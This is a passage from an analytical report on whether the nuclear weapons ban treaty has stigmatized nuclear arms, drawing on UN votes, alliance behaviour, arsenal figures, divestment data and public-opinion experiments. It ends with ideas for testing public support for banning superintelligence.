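Russia is harder to explain, because no campaign group could threaten its government and in 2016 it kept no nuclear weapons in allied countries, yet it skipped every conference and voted no. It may have wanted to protect an arsenal that offsets NATO's stronger conventional forces. Exposure to criticism at home helps explain why the Western powers argued so much, but a state with little exposure may be just as opposed to a ban.

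The division did not last. Since 2018 the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution urging states to join the TPNW. The First Committee passed the first one by 122 votes to 41, with 16 abstentions, according to ICAN's *122 states reaffirm their support for the nuclear ban treaty* (2018). On 3 December 2026 the full Assembly passed the latest version by 124 to 44, with 13 abstentions. All nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to しんぶん赤旗's *核禁条約参加呼びかけ/９年連続 国連総会決議/日本は反対* (2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper.

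China, India and Pakistan could abstain at little risk when the vote was only on whether other countries should hold talks. The annual resolution calls on them to join a treaty that would require them to disarm, and they now vote with the United States. They probably abstained earlier out of diplomatic courtesy rather than shame.

The day after the 2026 vote, the treaty's first review conference ended in New York. The parties agreed by consensus on a political declaration and nine decisions, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. No nuclear power had joined the treaty, so none could block the consensus.

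American votes against the TPNW have also become a less precise measure of what Washington thinks of the ban, because the United States now opposes a much wider range of UN disarmament texts. In 2025 it began to demand votes on resolutions that states had previously adopted by consensus, and to oppose others that it had once supported or let pass, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. One of these concerned an arms race in outer space.

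Japan's behaviour is more informative about reputation. It has voted against the TPNW resolution nine years in a row, but it sponsors its own, milder resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons. The Assembly passed Japan's resolution on the same day in 2026 by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. The resolution merely notes that the TPNW exists, as しんぶん赤旗 points out. It lets a government that relies on American nuclear weapons present itself as a leader on disarmament, and Japan would have little need to do that if no one at home or abroad cared.

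### Wounded reputation or alliance management?

Supporters of the ban take the resistance as a sign of success, because governments rarely put this much effort into fighting a rule they consider harmless. ICAN argued that the leaked paper proved the United States expected a ban to have a significant impact even without the nuclear-armed states.

Alliance management could also explain this effort, even if the nuclear powers felt no shame. Gibbons and Herzog explain that the United States protects its allies partly to keep them from building their own bombs. An ally that renounced this protection would disturb American policy on both deterrence and nonproliferation. Brad Roberts, a former senior US defence official quoted by Sauer and Reveraert, was worried about what allies would stop doing. He warned of "significant damage to the US nuclear umbrella" if the treaty entered into force with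 US allies as members.

The content of the 2016 paper also suggests that the United States was acting to manage its alliances rather than out of hurt feelings. One reader who discussed the paper on Arms Control Law found little legal argument in it and mostly warnings about military and strategic effects. The United States also concentrated on allies and partners whose cooperation it needed. Alliance management explains the 2020 letter less well, because most of the treaty's parties had no role in American nuclear plans. A wish to delay the treaty's entry into force, and the legal claims that might follow, would explain the letter better than either motive.

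There are a few signs that the nuclear powers were uncomfortable about their reputation. According to Sauer and Reveraert, a senior representative of a nuclear-armed state told a closed seminar in Brussels that he or she preferred people to stigmatize the weapons rather than the countries that have them. This is a single remark, but the speaker had less reason to perform for the public in a private meeting. William Perry, US defence secretary under Bill Clinton, welcomed the treaty as a step towards "delegitimizing nuclear war as an acceptable risk", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*. He condemned nuclear war but left open whether a state may own the weapons, so his statement supports the older taboo on use more than a new stigma on possession.

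The explanations also overlap. A critic of the treaty quoted by Sauer and Reveraert admits that rejecting it outright is "politically uncomfortable for many umbrella states", because they are democracies and generally like to follow international norms. American officials may feel no stigma themselves and still worry that Dutch or Norwegian voters do. In that case the stigma is real but affects the allies, and Washington is applying pressure to contain it.

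Several kinds of evidence could help separate a wounded reputation from alliance management:

| Evidence | Expected if reputation hurt | Expected if alliances were the concern | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the powers lobby | Many states, including those with no military value | Hosts, umbrella states and close partners | Mostly allies and partners; the 2020 letter is an exception |
| What officials write in private | Embarrassment, legitimacy, public opinion | Bases, ships, exercises, nuclear planning | The 2016 paper is mostly military |
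| Nuclear powers without dependent allies | They defend themselves too | They stay fairly quiet | China, India and Pakistan were less active than the West |
| Concessions | Changes in weapons policy to reduce criticism | Reassurance for allies | No nuclear power has credited the treaty with a change in its arsenal |

On balance, this record suggests that the nuclear powers resisted the treaty mainly to manage their alliances, and secondly to protect themselves legally. But the evidence is lopsided, because most of it comes from the United States, and a military paper for NATO would naturally focus on military matters. Internal British and French papers would be a better test, since both countries have their own nuclear weapons and neither has to persuade other countries to host them. Britain normally opens government records after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until about 2037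 to learn whether ministers discussing the 2017 boycott worried about how it looked.

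## State conduct since 2021: membership, alliances, arsenals and investment

If the TPNW has stigmatized nuclear weapons, at least some of what governments and investors do should have changed since it took effect in January 2021. Governments have decided whether to join the treaty, send observers to its meetings, and build or dismantle warheads. Banks and pension funds have bought or sold shares in the companies that make the weapons. Most of what governments have done is already public, though ministers' private views of the treaty may stay secret until the archives open.

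### Who joined

The treaty reached 50 ratifications in October 2020, about three years after it opened for signature. *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Gibbons and Herzog, 2022) reports 66 parties at the time of their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. *Status of Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Hiroshima for Peace, 2024) lists 70 in January 2024, and there were 75 by November 2026. The pace of ratification fell from roughly 16 states a year at first to about two a year since mid-2022.

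The UN's official record, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, still counts a state as a signatory after it ratifies, so its totals for signatories and parties overlap. In March 2025 it listed 94 signatories and 73 parties. Only 25 of the signatories had not ratified, so 98 states had signed or joined. Kyrgyzstan's signature that September raised the total to 99, and two more states raised it to 101 in 2026.

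The two states that took steps to join the ban treaty in 2025 had both renounced nuclear weapons long before. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reports that when Ghana promised to ratify, it cited its support for the treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Kyrgyzstan's foreign minister called his signature a natural continuation of his country's decision to help set up such a zone in Central Asia.

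By Norwegian People's Aid's count, 60 of the 74 parties to the TPNW at the end of 2025 already belonged to one of the five regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. Joining the treaty therefore required little change from these states. Their membership shows that many governments want the ban, but not that the ban made any of them give something up.

The table gives every state's position at the end of 2025. "Other supporters" have not signed the treaty but voted for it the last time they voted on it at the UN.

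| Region | Parties | Signed only | Other supporters | Undecided | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | 15 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Americas | 26 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Europe | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Oceania | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 25 | 41 | 13 | 44 |

The treaty's five European parties are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See. No nuclear-armed state, and no state under an ally's nuclear umbrella, has signed or joined. The undecided group shrank from 17 states in 2023 to 13 in 2025, while the opposed group stayed at 44 in 2025. The treaty has therefore gained support among undecided states but has not yet reduced the opposition.

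Supporters point out that other treaties also grew slowly. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the TPNW has fewer parties than any of the other four main treaties on weapons of mass destruction had at the same age, but since the pandemic it has grown at about the same pace as the NPT and the biological weapons ban once did. This comparison is too favorable to the TPNW, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to both of those treaties from the day they took effect. Each new party was therefore joining a rule that several great powers had already accepted.

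### The first review conference

The parties met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. Their declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It also calls nuclear weapons a fundamental threat to every state's security.

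The parties wrote of the "fallacy" of deterrence in Vienna in 2022, and they have since developed their security argument further. Kuramitsu (2025), in *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*, describes an Austrian-led study of how other countries' arsenals endanger the parties, with advice on how to challenge deterrence. The parties can use the study to answer critics who have long complained that the ban ignored security, by replying that they have security interests too and that nobody consulted them before putting those interests at risk.

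The conference's main practical result was a programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. Through it, the UN will match affected communities with voluntary offers of help from governments, charities and others. The parties had also been studying an international trust fund since 2022 to pay for victims' care and for cleaning up test sites. They put off creating it but promised to keep working towards one. A fund is hard to set up partly because the states that carried out the tests are outside the treaty and have no duty to pay into it.

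*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The parties asked them to keep humans in control of their weapons and warned that artificial intelligence in command and early-warning systems could raise the risk of nuclear war.

Melissa Parke of ICAN told reporters that the conference had affected the nuclear powers anyway. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had widened its compensation law for test victims during the conference. Parke said both governments knew that the treatment of test victims was a key issue at the conference. The timing is suggestive, but a law usually takes months to prepare, and she offered no evidence that the conference prompted either step. Even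 if it did, these steps were amends for past tests, and both countries kept their nuclear weapons.

Mabhongo took the turnout as a sign of growing interest. The Associated Press reported that all 75 parties and all 26 signatories attended, along with 46 observers. The party and signatory figures equal the treaty's full membership, so they may count members rather than attendees. In March 2025, only 55 of the 73 parties had attended.

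### Allies that observed and then stopped

A state can observe the treaty's meetings without joining, which lets a nervous ally of a nuclear power show sympathy with little commitment. Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the June 2022 meeting in Vienna, as did Finland and Sweden, which were about to join NATO. They agreed with the goal of disarmament, and Germany welcomed the treaty's provisions on helping victims. Norway warned that its presence was not a step towards ratification, because the treaty "would be incompatible with our NATO obligations".

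The clearest effect the TPNW has had on allied governments is that some have attended its meetings. In 2016 the United States asked its allies to stay away from any negotiations, and all but the Netherlands did. Six years later, with Russia at war in Ukraine, four NATO members attended a meeting held under the treaty, whose declared aim was to delegitimize the weapons that protected them.

The effect did not last, and by the third meeting, in March 2025, the allies had largely stopped observing. Belgium, Germany and Norway, which had come to the second meeting, skipped the third. According to Kuramitsu, a NATO diplomat told a Hiroshima newspaper that the allies had consulted one another and decided not to go. She reports that Albania came for the first day and then left, while Norwegian People's Aid records no attendance by any umbrella state that opposes the treaty.

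Japan has never sent official observers to the treaty's meetings, despite strong domestic pressure. Nihon Hidankyo, the main organization of atomic bomb survivors, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, a few months before the third meeting. If public sympathy could persuade a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons to attend, it should have done so then.

The former observers have also taken a larger part in nuclear planning. Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden all appear to have sent aircraft to NATO's nuclear strike exercise in October 2025. They include every European NATO member or future member that Gibbons and Herzog list as an observer in Vienna three years earlier.

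### The war in Ukraine and the return of hosting

The war in Ukraine gave both sides of the nuclear debate new arguments, but European governments have mostly acted on the arguments for deterrence. Gibbons and Herzog point out that when Russia invaded, Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its soil and had no nuclear-armed protector. Since 2025 European governments have also worried that the United States might not defend them, so some have looked to France for protection.

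| Country | What it did or said | When |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Announced that Russian nuclear weapons had arrived; later received Russia's Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads | 2023–2025 |
| United Kingdom | Let the United States prepare a base in Suffolk for nuclear bombs; decided to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry them | 2022–2025 |
| Poland | Its president asked for American weapons and then said he was open to French ones | March–April 2025 |
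| Lithuania | Its defence minister said the country could revisit its constitutional ban on hosting | March 2025 |
| Denmark | Its prime minister said "everything has to be on the table" | 2025 |
| Estonia | Its foreign minister would not rule out hosting | February 2026 |

Only the first two rows involve physical preparations, and even these are uncertain. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus claimed in December 2024 to have dozens of Russian warheads, but satellite images show only new security features at a depot suitable for storing them. Russia says it keeps control of any warheads there, as the United States does with its bombs in Europe. American bombs may have returned to Britain after more than 15 years, though neither government will confirm it. American bombs never left NATO's other five host states, which hold about 100 to 120, and the United States has recently replaced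 the older types with a newer model.

The statements in the other rows still matter because they show what politicians now feel able to say. European hosts still will not confirm that they have American bombs, yet a Polish president has publicly asked for some. Leaders in Denmark and Lithuania have openly reconsidered their countries' old restrictions. If hosting carried a growing stigma, politicians would be more reluctant to discuss it.

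Campaigners acknowledge the trend. ICAN Europe (2026) accused Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden of taking up forms of nuclear cooperation that weaken the NPT. During 2025 and early 2026, some officials and politicians in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea increasingly discussed acquiring their own nuclear weapons, despite their countries' promises under the NPT.

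The TPNW may still have restrained some governments, since even more allies might have asked for weapons without it. But no government that declined to host them has given the treaty as its reason, at least among the countries in this debate. Russia's conduct and doubts about Washington explain the change well enough without the treaty.

### Arsenals since the treaty

The number of warheads available for military use fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year states adopted the TPNW, and has risen every year since. At the start of 2026 it was 9,745, an increase of 473, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The world total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling. It dropped by 144 in 2025 because Russia and the United States dismantled retired warheads. Both countries now dismantle fewer each year, so the total could soon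 rise for the first time since 1986.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, made the estimates below.

| State | All warheads | Available for use | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | Growing |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | Stable, with plans to grow |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing |
| France | 370 | 290 | Announced an increase in March 2026 |
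| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Raised its ceiling in 2021; no sign yet of an increase |
| India | 190 | 190 | Growing |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Growing |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Growing |

The TPNW has had no visible effect on possession. Nor is it to blame for the increase in arsenals, which comes from rivalries that would exist without it. In March 2026, France's president told the public that the country's arsenal would grow for the first time in decades. This is probably the most discouraging development for the theory behind the ban, because stigma was supposed to work first on democracies.

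France also said that it would stop publishing the exact size of its stockpile. In 2021 Britain stopped disclosing how many warheads it deploys, and the second Trump administration has not continued the American practice of declassifying the total. The reason for this secrecy is probably military, since uncertainty about numbers makes an enemy's planning harder. A supporter of the ban might see it as a sign of shame, but governments embarrassed by their arsenals would be unlikely to announce that they meant to enlarge them.

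The NPT, the older route to disarmament, has done no better. Its review conference ended without agreement on 22 May 2026, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

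The five recognized nuclear powers quarrelled in public throughout the conference, yet they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. In the final version, they were asked only for "constructive dialogue". The majority won on one point, keeping a passage supporting the nuclear test ban treaty despite American objections. The TPNW got only brief mentions, according to IPS (2026).

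The last three NPT review conferences failed over disputes about the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, and the first failed two years before the TPNW existed. This counts against Western governments' years of warnings that the TPNW would undermine the NPT.

### Banks, funds and the new European rules

Private investors looked like a promising target, because a bank can drop a weapons maker without weakening any country's defence. Norwegian People's Aid cites a February 2025 report by the campaigners PAX and ICAN, which counted 260 banks, pension funds, insurers and asset managers with significant dealings with 24 companies that make nuclear weapons. That was about 9 per cent fewer than the 287 in the previous year's report. The number has fallen every year since the treaty took effect.

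This is the only measure on which conduct has moved steadily in the campaign's direction, but it counts institutions, not money, so a small fund that sells its shares changes the total as much as a giant bank that does the same. An institution can also leave the list because a loan ended or because it reduced its holding for ordinary financial reasons. To credit the treaty, one would need to know how many of the institutions that left cited it and whether similar investors in countries with less campaigning behaved differently, which the total doesn't show.

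The companies do not seem to have felt much pressure. In 2018 a lawyer for Airbus, which helps make French nuclear missiles through its joint ventures, wrote to the campaign about the new treaty. Airbus did not try to distance itself from the missile work, and has said it regards its subsidiaries' activities as inseparable from the group's. Weapons makers also earn most of their money for this work from government contracts, so they can keep the business even if some shareholders sell.

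The figures end in August 2024, before much of Europe's rearmament. European Union policy has since become more favourable to investment in nuclear weapons companies. In late December 2025 the European Commission approved guidance that lets funds treat defence companies, including those involved in nuclear weapons, as compatible with environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. Many investors use these standards to decide what is ethical to own. The guidance is part of a package meant to raise up to €800 billion for defence.

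The guidance does not require any fund to buy such shares, and funds can keep their own exclusion rules. But a fund manager who once avoided nuclear weapons makers to earn an ethical label can now hold their shares and keep the label. The campaign had hoped that financial institutions would treat these companies like makers of landmines, but a major regulator now classes them with the rest of the arms industry. The next few counts by PAX and ICAN should show whether investors do the same.

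### Condemning nuclear threats

Russia's threats over Ukraine gave the parties their first chance to apply their rule to a particular state, and they disagreed about how. At the Vienna meeting in June 2022, Ireland and many European observers wanted a strong condemnation of Russia. Most parties did not mention the invasion in their speeches, and many saw Putin's threats as one more example of how all nuclear powers behave. The final declaration condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit" without naming any state.

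This wording can be defended on principle because it applies one standard to every nuclear-armed state, and the words "or implicit" cover deterrence itself, which depends on an unspoken threat. But it also did not name Russia when Russia's conduct was easiest to condemn. A stigma does little harm to its target if the accusers will not say whom they mean, and the omission made it easier for European governments to think that the treaty could not help them against Moscow.

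In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, declared at their summit in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Six G20 members, including Russia, have nuclear weapons. The sentence resembles the Vienna declaration of five months earlier. The two are plausibly linked, because Indonesia, which hosted the summit, had signed the TPNW and helped write a paper for the Vienna meeting on how to spread the treaty's norms.

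The link is plausible but unproven. Russia's threats gave the other G20 members an obvious reason to object regardless of the TPNW, and the taboo on using nuclear weapons is much older than the treaty. Drafts of the G20 text, or accounts by its negotiators, could show whether diplomats borrowed the idea from Vienna. Without such evidence, supporters can fairly claim only that the TPNW helped keep suitable language in circulation.

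The sentence may still be useful to them, as the humanitarian phrase of 2010 was. The G20 wording is stronger, since a government that calls nuclear threats inadmissible has to explain how that fits with a policy of deterrence. So far it has not changed Russia's conduct. In September 2025, Russian and Belarusian forces rehearsed launching tactical nuclear weapons in a joint exercise near NATO's border.

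## Surveys and experiments: does public support survive official opposition?

The ban's supporters expected voters in nuclear-armed and allied democracies to press their governments to change policy. Most of those governments have instead moved further from the ban. The reason may be that voters don't want the ban, that officials can talk them out of supporting it, or that governments ignore them. An ordinary poll cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures opinion before people hear the opposing arguments. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and ask every group the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the information.

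### Americans and the official case against the ban

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports such an experiment, conducted on 1,219 Americans in August 2019. Everyone read basic information about the treaty. One group then said whether the United States should ratify it, while the other groups first read either an official criticism of the treaty or a message about what other people thought of it. The criticisms concerned national security, the treaty's weakness as an institution, and the harm it might do to the NPT.

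*75 years after Hiroshima, here are 4 things to know* (Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports that 64.7 per cent of respondents wanted their government to ratify the treaty when they were given no criticism of it. Short official arguments about security or institutions each lowered support by nearly 20 percentage points, to as low as 45.5 per cent. That drop left the treaty without a majority and amounted to about three in ten of its supporters. The other official messages lowered support by less.

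The same arguments had little effect on people's general opposition to nuclear arms. Even Americans who were sceptical of the treaty still wanted the weapons eliminated eventually. Officials could therefore turn people against the treaty without making them view the weapons more favourably. This is a problem for a campaign based on stigma, because a voter can dislike nuclear weapons and still accept the government's reasons for keeping them.

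The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of official arguments in one respect, because no campaigner answered them. It also measured opinion immediately, and some of the effect might have worn off within weeks. But the 64.7 per cent support is artificial too, because those respondents had just read a description of the treaty that included no objections. Neither figure shows what Americans would think after a long public debate.

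Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reanalysed the data and got the same main results. They found no coding errors that would change the conclusions, and the results held when they classified party supporters differently. They also found that women responded more to the security argument and men to the institutional one. A reanalysis of the same data cannot show whether a new sample would react the same way.

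In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) said the difference between men and women surprised them. They had not registered a prediction about gender before the survey, so the pattern needs another test before campaigners design messages around it. They also wondered whether the arguments would have the same effect after Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

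### Why Japanese opinion did not move

The same researchers got a very different result when they surveyed 1,333 people in Japan that August (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog 2020, *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*). Among those who read no criticism, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent were opposed and 7.3 per cent were undecided. Support was at least 65 per cent in every demographic group and 72 per cent among voters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party.

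Four other groups each read one argument against the treaty:

- It might undermine the American nuclear umbrella over Japan.
- It was a weak institution with no effective way to verify disarmament.
- It might damage the long-standing norms of the NPT.
- Most other people who had taken the survey, 74 per cent, did not support it. The researchers invented this figure and told respondents so afterwards.

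None of them produced a statistically significant change from the baseline, and support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent in every group. With about 260 to 280 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a fall of four or five points, but it would probably have detected a fall of nearly 20.

The obvious explanation is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Another is that Japanese people have heard these arguments for years, so they learned little from reading them again. The timing may also have raised support for the treaty. The survey ran from 9 to 12 August, starting on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when survivors and memorial ceremonies are in the news. In a poll by the broadcaster NHK the same year, support for joining was lower, at 65.9 per cent.

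Baron and colleagues concluded that Japanese leaders could not avoid the treaty, and suggested that the government might at least send a delegation to the first meeting of its parties, which it did not do. Public support withstood official arguments best in Japan, but it has not changed the government's policy.

### Joining alone or joining together

The question "Should your country join?" can mean several things. In September 2020 the Dutch polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 adults in the Netherlands to rate five options on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

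| Option | In favour |
|---|---|
| Join only when all the nuclear-weapon states join | 59% |
| Join only when other European NATO members join | 49% |
| Join regardless of what allies do | 48% |
| Never join | 13% |

A large majority rejected the fifth option, which was to join only when the United States does. Support for joining alone was highest among people aged 30 or under, at 59 per cent, and was 53 per cent among women. Among voters of the four parties then in government, 67 per cent opposed it.

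The figures add up to well over 100 per cent, so many people agreed with options that contradict each other. The survey's margin of error, up to 5.1 points, was also too large to show whether a majority was for or against joining alone. The survey did not measure whether people realized how unlikely the most popular option was, and some may have chosen it as a polite way of saying no.

Even so, the survey helps explain how Dutch governments have resisted a public sympathetic to the treaty. Only 13 per cent of respondents rejected it outright, so campaigners can claim wide support, but a minister can reply that most people want to join when the nuclear powers do, which is close to the government's own policy. The campaign's theory requires an ally to join before the nuclear powers do, and most respondents did not favour that.

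### The same people accept the bomb

*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) has the widest evidence on this point, from a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. A strong majority in every country supported the TPNW. Average support was almost the same in countries with an American nuclear guarantee (about 75 per cent) as in non-nuclear countries without one (77 per cent).

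In every country, a majority also approved of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on one of its allies. Across the whole sample, 53 per cent approved even if the attack was purely conventional. The share of people who wanted their own government to build nuclear weapons, or add to those it had, was 85 per cent in Egypt, 75 per cent in India, 69 per cent in South Korea and 66 per cent in Turkey. Majorities also wanted a national bomb in Indonesia (62 per cent) and Nigeria (56 per cent), which are both parties to the TPNW.

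The survey's wording probably made the treaty sound more appealing. The question described a United Nations treaty "which seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide", which respondents could easily take to mean that every country would disarm at the same time. In practice, a country that joins gives up its own weapons or its ally's nuclear protection while its enemies keep their weapons. The Dutch answers suggest that this distinction matters a great deal.

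People can consistently hold both views, since they may want disarmament in the long run and protection until then, or want other countries to disarm first. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* cites research finding that Americans are significantly more likely to call nuclear use unacceptable when an adversary does it than when the United States does. Such a double standard makes it harder to build a stigma that is meant to apply to all nuclear-armed states equally.

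Some experiments with more detailed scenarios have found alarming support for nuclear use, but the results depend on the scenario. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that nearly 60 per cent of Americans would back a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers. In a simulated crisis in 2018, 85 per cent of Japanese respondents would not support American nuclear use against North Korea, even if North Korea had launched a nuclear strike on Japan. In 2023, however, Japan was among the 24 countries where most people approved of retaliation for an attack on an ally. The change could be due to the war in Ukraine, or to people responding differently in a simulated crisis than to a single question. Europeans mostly opposed nuclear use in all four scenarios researchers gave them, and officials and experts were even more reluctant than the public,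 according to Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*.

### When official messages work

Political scientists call messages from politicians and experts "elite cues". People rely on them most when they know little about a subject, and few know much about nuclear treaties. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2023. Only 15 per cent knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Once the researchers explained the treaty, 94 per cent called it important for American security.

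People who form an opinion within a minute may abandon it as quickly. The same three researchers argue in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025) that the public judges these treaties by simple rules of thumb, so politicians and experts can change people's minds by appealing to the same rules. The article combines a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland with an experiment on elite cues in the first two countries. Over 85 per cent of the survey's 5,002 respondents favoured a new arms control treaty with Russia, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024). Respondents worried most that Russia would cheat. A government that wanted to reject a treaty could therefore argue that other states would cheat, and the TPNW is vulnerable to that argument because its verification is weak.

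Who delivers the message may matter as well. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) found that on some international issues almost any expert can shift opinion, while on others only messages tied to a political party have an effect. If nuclear disarmament became a party issue in the United States, official arguments might persuade only one party's voters.

The public does not always follow its leaders, however. Russian officials and commentators have talked freely about nuclear strikes since 2022, but Peace Research Center Prague's *New publication* reports that Russians' approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO has not changed significantly since before the invasion. Like the Japanese result, this suggests that a long-settled aversion is harder to change than a new opinion about a treaty.

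Campaigners' own messages have mixed effects. Vranka (2024) had one group read arguments against deterrence, such as that India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999 although both had nuclear weapons. These readers became less convinced that deterrence works and less favourable to nuclear weapons, but their policy preferences did not change significantly. In the American experiment on the TPNW, official messages changed views of the treaty but not of nuclear weapons. Attitudes to the weapons and to the treaty seem only loosely connected, so making people dislike nuclear weapons more may do little to increase support for the treaty.

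*Disarming Arguments* (2021), an American survey on abolishing nuclear weapons, found that arguments about the weapons' cost were the least persuasive.

### Praise worked and shame did not

None of these experiments tested the effect of foreign governments condemning a country, which is central to the stigma strategy. An experiment with American respondents came closer by comparing the effects of praise and shaming by other countries over a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise made respondents more willing for the United States to join, but shaming did not.

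This result counts against the simplest version of the campaign's theory, in which foreign disapproval makes citizens uncomfortable and they demand a change. People who identify with their country may take foreign criticism as an attack on themselves, as many Austrians seem to have done in 2000. But the result shows only that shaming failed to raise support, not that it backfires.

It is also a limited test of stigma. Reading a critical statement once is very different from losing status for years, and Adler-Nissen would not call a statement without consequences stigmatization. The treaty was imaginary, and Americans do not regard explosive weapons in general as a symbol of national rank. Dutch or Belgian voters might react differently from Americans, since small countries depend more on a good reputation abroad.

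Praise, like stigma, relies on a state's wish for good standing. West Germany accepted its stigma partly because this brought readmission and respect, and South Africa still gets credit for dismantling its bombs. The TPNW's parties could similarly celebrate the first NATO member to stop hosting nuclear weapons as a leader, instead of treating it as a repentant offender. They have less to offer the United States, which already gets plenty of respect.

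### Do officials listen?

Public support can change policy only if officials take notice. Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Marek Vranka and Stephen Herzog tested whether they do in an experiment published in November 2025. Their participants were 103 members of the British parliament, 406 British government employees and 420 American ones. Each imagined advising the prime minister or president after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of troops and civilians. Some read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it.

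| Participants | Would advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | If the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The effect on parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because so few were surveyed. When the scenario was retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, public opinion had a smaller effect, which was significant only for British government employees.

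Florian Eblenkamp of ICAN published a response to the study, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"*. The study offers campaigners some encouragement, since it suggests that officials do not ignore the public even on nuclear questions. But officials responded to a public that favored using nuclear weapons just as they did to one that opposed it. The participants were government employees from an online panel, not ministers, and they were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Leaving a nuclear alliance takes years and involves other governments, which gives officials more reasons to override a poll.

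Japan's government refused to join the treaty even though three-quarters of the public supported it, a majority almost as large as those in the invented polls. The most likely reason is that few people vote on the issue. *Disarming Arguments* notes that the public has largely lost interest in nuclear disarmament. A government can safely disappoint a large majority that cares more about prices or pensions. By contrast, the Dutch petition forced a parliamentary debate although only a small fraction of voters had signed it.

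### How to test support for banning superintelligence

A poll that asks only whether governments should ban or slow superintelligence measures opinion before anyone has made the case against a ban. Its result corresponds to the 64.7 per cent in the American nuclear experiment. The most obvious reply from American officials would be that China will build superintelligence first, and Chinese officials could say the same about the United States. This is a security argument, one of the two kinds that most reduced American support for the TPNW.

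To find out whether support survives, researchers would need to give the rival argument to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with those of people who had not read it. The nuclear surveys suggest some other variations:

- Ask separately about a ban that binds both the United States and China and a ban that binds only the respondent's own country.
- Tell some people that inspectors might be unable to detect a secret project.
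- Let some people read a campaigner's reply to each official argument.
- Ask whether people want their own country to have superintelligence, even if they support a ban.
- Ask how much the issue would affect their vote.

Researchers have run a similar experiment on military AI in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk that an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Earlier work, mostly on Americans, had left it unclear whether people firmly objected to these weapons on moral grounds or judged them by the circumstances.

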